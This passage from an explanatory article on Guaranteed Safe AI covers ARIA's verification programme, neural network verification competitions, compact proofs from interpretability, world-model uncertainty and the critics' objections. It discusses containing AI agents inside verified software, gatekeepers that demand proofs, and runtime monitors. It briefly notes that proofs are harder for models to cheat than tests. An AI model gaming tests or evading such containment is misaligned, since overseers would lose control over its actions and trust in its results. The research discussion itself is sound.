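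Dalrymple became the programme's Technical Advisor, and Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, became Programme Director. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely in the time available. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA has put £22m into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are correct.

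Ammann starts there because formal verification already works for security software but takes too much effort. In the earlier American programme HACMS, formally verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of which was a helicopter that can carry a crew. But the effort needed for a proof grows steeply with the size of the system, and she expects AI to reduce it.

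### Verified software that doesn't come from a network

This brings ARIA closer to Tegmark. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple described the new challenge for AI models, which is essentially vericoding, as "can you write code that carries a proof verified by a trusted kernel?" (The kernel is the small program that checks proofs.) He also expected AI companies to use ARIA's tools to train their models, because a proof is harder to cheat than a set of tests.

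Tegmark wants verified code because it can replace a network that has learned something valuable, whereas ARIA's projects start from a specification and may have no trained network to replace. Dalrymple's leading example was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Programmers have known how to write firewalls for decades, but it is hard to prove that one has no exploitable flaw, and extracting an algorithm from a neural network wouldn't help with that.

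Some of these proofs also need no model of the physical world, because a requirement such as never letting through a message without valid credentials is an input-output specification. In its current cybersecurity call, ARIA asks applicants to state the attacks and assumptions that their proofs cover. This is a much smaller task than modelling a power grid and the people who depend on it.

The programme still uses neural networks. Ammann repeats Dalrymple's point that a network is a continuous function, which the programme's modelling language must be able to express. For physical systems, she describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup, which developers would certify as a unit.

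The research ARIA funds fits this description. ARIA lists 22 projects on the underlying theory, whose task is to define languages for world models, specifications, neural network controllers and proof certificates. Several involve verifying AI systems. Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham works on supermartingale certificates, the family that includes the function V above, and Alessandro Abate's team at Oxford works on formally certifying AI agents. According to ARIA's *Funded projects* page, Stefano Gogioso's project at the company Hashberg, on faster calculations for verifying neural networks, had closed by September 2026. None of the 22 project titles refers to extracting programs from networks.

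The eight cybersecurity projects range from protecting code on millions of Android devices to containing AI agents. To contain an agent, verified software would surround it and limit what it can do, while the agent itself could remain an unverified neural network.

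## Where the two approaches part, and the evidence on each point

Tegmark and Omohundro want to turn the policy into code, while Dalrymple and Ammann want to write down the world model and can leave the policy in a neural network. The choice between these plans depends partly on whether the policy code or the world model is easier to produce in a form that people can audit and proof tools can use.

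### Chess rules and chess players

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world model may be much simpler than the AI system. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, but a program that plays chess well is far more complicated. Euclid's axioms are likewise shorter than a program that is good at proving theorems from them.

The argument is plausible for the equipment on a power grid, because power flow follows well-known equations and engineers have written comparable models by hand for aircraft controllers. By contrast, most programs that researchers have extracted from networks are about 20 lines long. Nora Ammann points out in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the same world model and specification can be reused for one AI system after another, whereas an extracted policy is out of date as soon as developers retrain the network.

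But chess is an unusually favourable example, because its rules cover everything that happens on the board. A short world model also doesn't guarantee a short proof. Knowing the rules of chess doesn't make it easy to prove that a particular program never loses as White. And sometimes the policy is simpler than the world model. A thermostat's policy takes one line of code, while a model of how heat moves through the building takes many more.

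The argument is weakest when the world model has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. They suggest listing what a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the verifier to cover every case. If an engineer in the control room might follow the controller's advice, ignore it or do the opposite, the controller has to be safe in all three cases. This keeps the model readable, but a longer list makes the requirement harder to meet. For example, no controller can guarantee a hospital's power supply if the engineer might open any breaker at any time.

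Dalrymple and colleagues call the choice "ultimately an empirical question" that may have different answers in different domains. One test would be to give two teams the same small grid and have one extract the controller's policy while the other writes the world model. Outside experts could look for errors planted in each, and the teams could compare how well the resulting controllers perform.

Ammann expects GS AI to work best where the science is solid and chaotic dynamics don't dominate, as with electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots. These limits also show where the chess argument is most convincing.

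### What a proof about code leaves out

Even from a perfect extraction of the grid controller, the operator could not tell whether a hospital will lose power, because that also depends on how the grid responds.

The same limit applies when the surroundings are just other software. A commenter on Andrew Dickson's critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, says a proof can show that a C program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but not that a series of ordinary requests from the program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, unless the proof includes a description of that server. Dickson makes a similar point about the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. The guarantee covered the internal design of the lander's onboard software, but not the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer.

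Omohundro responds that systems should be designed so that the important requirements are easy to verify. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he describes a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it makes only sequences on a list drawn up by a biosafety board. The machine doesn't have to work out which sequences are dangerous, and the proof needs no model of biology, because the board has already made the biological judgements. If the board approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the proof will still be valid and the machine will make it.

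This point is a matter of logic, so it needs no experiment. However, the world model can be very small. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the world model for translating code between programming languages consists only of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't dispute that claims about harm need a world model. In his 2023 talk, Tegmark proposed outlawing artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as the law forbids selling drugs without them, and a bound on harm is a claim about outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite Tegmark and Omohundro for the most ambitious kind of world model, which would be formally verified against the basic laws of physics.

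### Proofs about networks left intact

The two sides differ more on whether anyone can prove useful things about a network without rewriting it. An annual competition gives the best picture of what current tools can do, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The tool must prove the property or find an input that violates it. In the main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It calculates ranges layer by layer, as in the earlier example of a single unit, but with more precise methods. When the ranges are too wide, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately.

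The networks varied greatly in size:

| Task | Weights | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Power systems | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 |
| Image recognition with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image recognition with VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,000 |

Even VGGNet16 is about 7,000 times smaller than a language model with a trillion parameters. The properties being proved matter as much as the network's size. Many of the image problems concern local robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel of one picture changes by a tiny amount. A proof for one picture doesn't cover another. A grid controller needs a guarantee for every possible combination of readings and for the long sequence of commands that follows. The 94% success rate is for problems that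 researchers in the field proposed and the competing teams voted on, so it isn't an estimate for networks in general.

The tools themselves are another source of error. The organisers marked 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. They hope eventually to require a checkable proof with each positive result. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. *TorchLean* (2026) addresses both problems by defining, running and verifying networks inside Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

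The two sides mostly agree about the largest models. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, thinks their weights are intractable to reason about. Ammann largely accepts this and replies that GS AI doesn't depend on proofs about such models. Omohundro also thinks current verification methods are unlikely to be practical for transformers. He would leave the large model as it is and add a gatekeeper that requires a proof with each solution the model proposes. The open question is therefore about networks of intermediate size that control something directly.

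Sanjit Seshia, a co-author of the 2024 paper, has proposed replacing such a network with a simplified abstraction in the proof, an idea that Dalrymple and colleagues summarise. For the grid controller, the abstraction might be that the network cuts generation by 5 to 20 megawatts whenever a line is above 90% of its capacity. An engineer could then prove that the grid stays safe for any cut in that range.

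The abstraction only has to include everything the network might do, so it can be short and imprecise, whereas extracted code has to reproduce what the network does. A network verifier is still needed to prove that the real network stays within the range the abstraction allows, but this is a narrower task than proving that the whole grid is safe. Seshia also recommends writing the specification for the whole system, because engineers can formally define a collision but not a pedestrian in a camera image.

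### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach between these two. The researchers kept the network but used an understanding of its algorithm to shorten the proof about its performance.

They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. One way to prove a network's exact accuracy is to run it on all of them, but the computation required rises steeply as the lists get longer.

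The weights implement a simple method. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one lower, then copies what it attends to. For the list 12, 40, 7, 39, it puts about 77% of its attention on 40, about 23% on 39 and almost none on the others, so the network outputs 40. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can therefore examine only lists with at most three different numbers and use the worst of those cases to cover the rest.

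Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Three of them show the trade-off, with accuracy averaged over the 151 networks:

| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the learned algorithm | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third takes 16 times less computation than the second but loses another 25 points.

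The loss comes from small irregularities in the weights that the explanation doesn't cover. If 100 of these each push an output up or down by 0.01 at random, together they typically shift it by about 0.1. A proof with no information about how they combine has to allow for a shift of 1. Gross and colleagues call these "structureless errors" and identify their build-up as a key obstacle.

The problem gets worse in deeper networks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a bound of the form

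eᵢ ≤ Kᵢ eᵢ₋₁ + rᵢ,

where eᵢ is the error after layer i, Kᵢ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference, and rᵢ is the new error that it adds. If every layer can double a difference, an initial error of 0.001 can grow to about 1 after ten layers, even if no layer adds anything new.

Later work has extended the method. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of the same networks, since a better explanation should give a shorter proof or a stronger bound. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add numbers on a clock with 59 hours. They found that one layer approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron acting as a thin rectangle. This let them bound the layer's error without trying every input.

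In these studies, people had to work out an explanation for each kind of network. The 2026 paper instead uses a crosscoder, an automatically trained tool that describes the activity in many layers with a single list of features. On a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for individual layers of one type, but the bound for the whole model was vacuous, meaning it ruled nothing out.

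Because these proofs are about the network itself, they avoid the mismatch between a network and its extracted program. But they bound only average accuracy, and a guarantee of 95.3% allows failure on nearly one input in 20. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a stricter guarantee for vision networks. It uses network verifiers to find a circuit, a small part of a network responsible for some behaviour, and to prove that the circuit agrees with the full network throughout a region of inputs. The strongest evidence for leaving networks intact would be a useful bound on the harm a whole controller could cause over a long period, for every reading it could receive. Extracting a verified controller that performed equally well would favour Tegmark and Omohundro.

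### What AI-written proofs change

By 2026, AI had made proofs much easier to write. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), which examines AI-generated mathematics, explains that Lean turns the text a person or machine types into a complete derivation, which its kernel then checks. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026), a theoretical paper on machine learning, includes Lean proofs of its two central theorems and recommends the practice to others in the field.

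AI can also write the verification tools. The runner-up in the 2026 competition, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner. According to Ladner and colleagues, its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

Making proofs easier to produce directly helps the case for extraction, since the models in the vericoding benchmark did worse at proofs than at programs. It also helps with verifying intact networks, though less predictably. If the only available proof works through billions of cases, writing it automatically doesn't make it shorter. AI would also have to find explanations that make most of those cases unnecessary.

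Neither side gets a correct world model this way. Before the recent advances, Dickson argued that AI would probably help with proofs, but that many of the hardest problems come earlier, in modelling and specification.

### How far to trust the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how doubts about the world model weaken a guarantee. Let δ be the greatest chance that the model is wrong at any one step, given that it has been right so far. If the policy provably meets the specification in the model, the chance that it does so in reality for n steps is at least

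(1 − δ)ⁿ.

With δ = 10⁻⁴ and n = 1,000, this comes to 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90% confidence. A grid controller that acts every five seconds takes 1,000 steps in under an hour and a half. After 10,000 steps, or about 14 hours, confidence falls to 37%. These are lower bounds, because many errors in the model would do no harm, but they show that uncertainty about the model can easily outweigh a proven risk of one in 10,000.

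The value of δ has to come from evidence. If the model matches the grid for 30,000 steps in a row, that supports a δ of about 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, provided that future conditions resemble past ones. At five seconds a step, this test takes less than two days, but a test run over two mild days in June is weak evidence that the model will match the grid during an ice storm.

A guarantee over fewer steps is more reliable, because at the same error rate confidence is still 99% after 100 steps. Ammann suggests verifying the system for a limited period, then either verifying it again or moving it to a safe mode. She also argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 45. A proof that covers every possibility in a model will hold in reality if the model includes everything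 that could really happen, even if it also includes some things that couldn't.

### Learning a model that people can read

People can't write every world model by hand, and a neural network trained to predict the world would be as hard to audit as a neural controller. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes two ways to learn a readable model without interpreting any network's weights.

One approach is to have a language model write probabilistic programs, which make random choices. For the grid, such a program might draw a wind speed from last winter's records, then give each exposed line a 2% chance of failing if the wind exceeds a certain speed. Running it many times shows how often hospitals lose power. Engineers can read the 2% in the code and challenge it without knowing how the language model arrived at it. The main difficulty is making the programs accurate enough.

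Yoshua Bengio's proposal is to learn many theories of the world instead of a single model. Bayes' rule gives each theory T a weight in light of the data D:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) P(T).

A theory gains weight if it predicted the data well, and simpler theories start with more. Suppose a command has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a blackout under one theory of the grid, which has a weight of 90%, and a one in 100 chance under a rival theory, which has a weight of 10%. The weighted average is about one in 1,000, so a cautious operator would reject the command even though it looks safe under the leading theory.

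There are far too many possible theories to weigh them all exactly, so Bengio would train a neural network to produce theories roughly in proportion to their weights. He would also favor theories that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little loss. People could then inspect the theories, but they would have to trust that the network had found the important ones. More computation should improve the approximation, though this alone doesn't show how good it is at any given time.

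In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues developed the idea into Scientist AI, a system that explains the world without acting on it. It has a world model that proposes explanations and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. Both account for uncertainty in a Bayesian way. According to *AI and World Models* (2026), Bengio's short-term plans use neural networks for both parts. The same paper proposes a companion, Engineer AI, which would design systems and produce safety proofs for them that ordinary software could check. Those proofs would also depend on a world model, so Engineer AI would have many of the same difficulties as Scientist AI.

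### The critics and the replies

Dickson doubts that any of these models will be good enough. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that for the most serious threats from AI, the available symbols will severely simplify the world. Even a perfect model would need detailed data about the starting conditions. Someone would also have to establish that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect.

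Ammann accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model and that GS AI can't ensure complete safety. She replies that a model that allows for a range of starting conditions doesn't need exact measurements, and that monitoring the system while it runs adds another layer of defence. Cryptographic methods could tie a proof to a particular system, though people would also need to trust the hardware. She adds that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that GS AI at least makes them explicit.

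Dickson argues that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann proposes a narrower check of whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect people. The check would reject some harmless sequences, including useful gene therapies, but it involves only a tiny patch of cell membrane for each pair of proteins. But it wouldn't cover toxins, and nobody can yet do it reliably for every pair. Hatfield-Dodds said similar proposals would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

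Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where work on the 2024 paper began and turned down an offer to be a co-author. In a response to Ammann, he calls GS AI "vaporware" and objects that its advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that it is feasible, but advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. Ammann's main answer to this kind of objection is that securing power grids, water supplies and software would limit the damage that a hostile AI or person could do. That is a real benefit, but much less than a guarantee about the AI itself.

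He also argues that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only while the world model is right, and the monitor is there to detect when it isn't.

Hatfield-Dodds wants to see a demonstration. A convincing one would require publishing the world model, the specification and the bound in advance, then running a real system in conditions its designers hadn't chosen. ARIA's physical projects might have provided several such demonstrations, but the programme has dropped the next round of funding for those projects.
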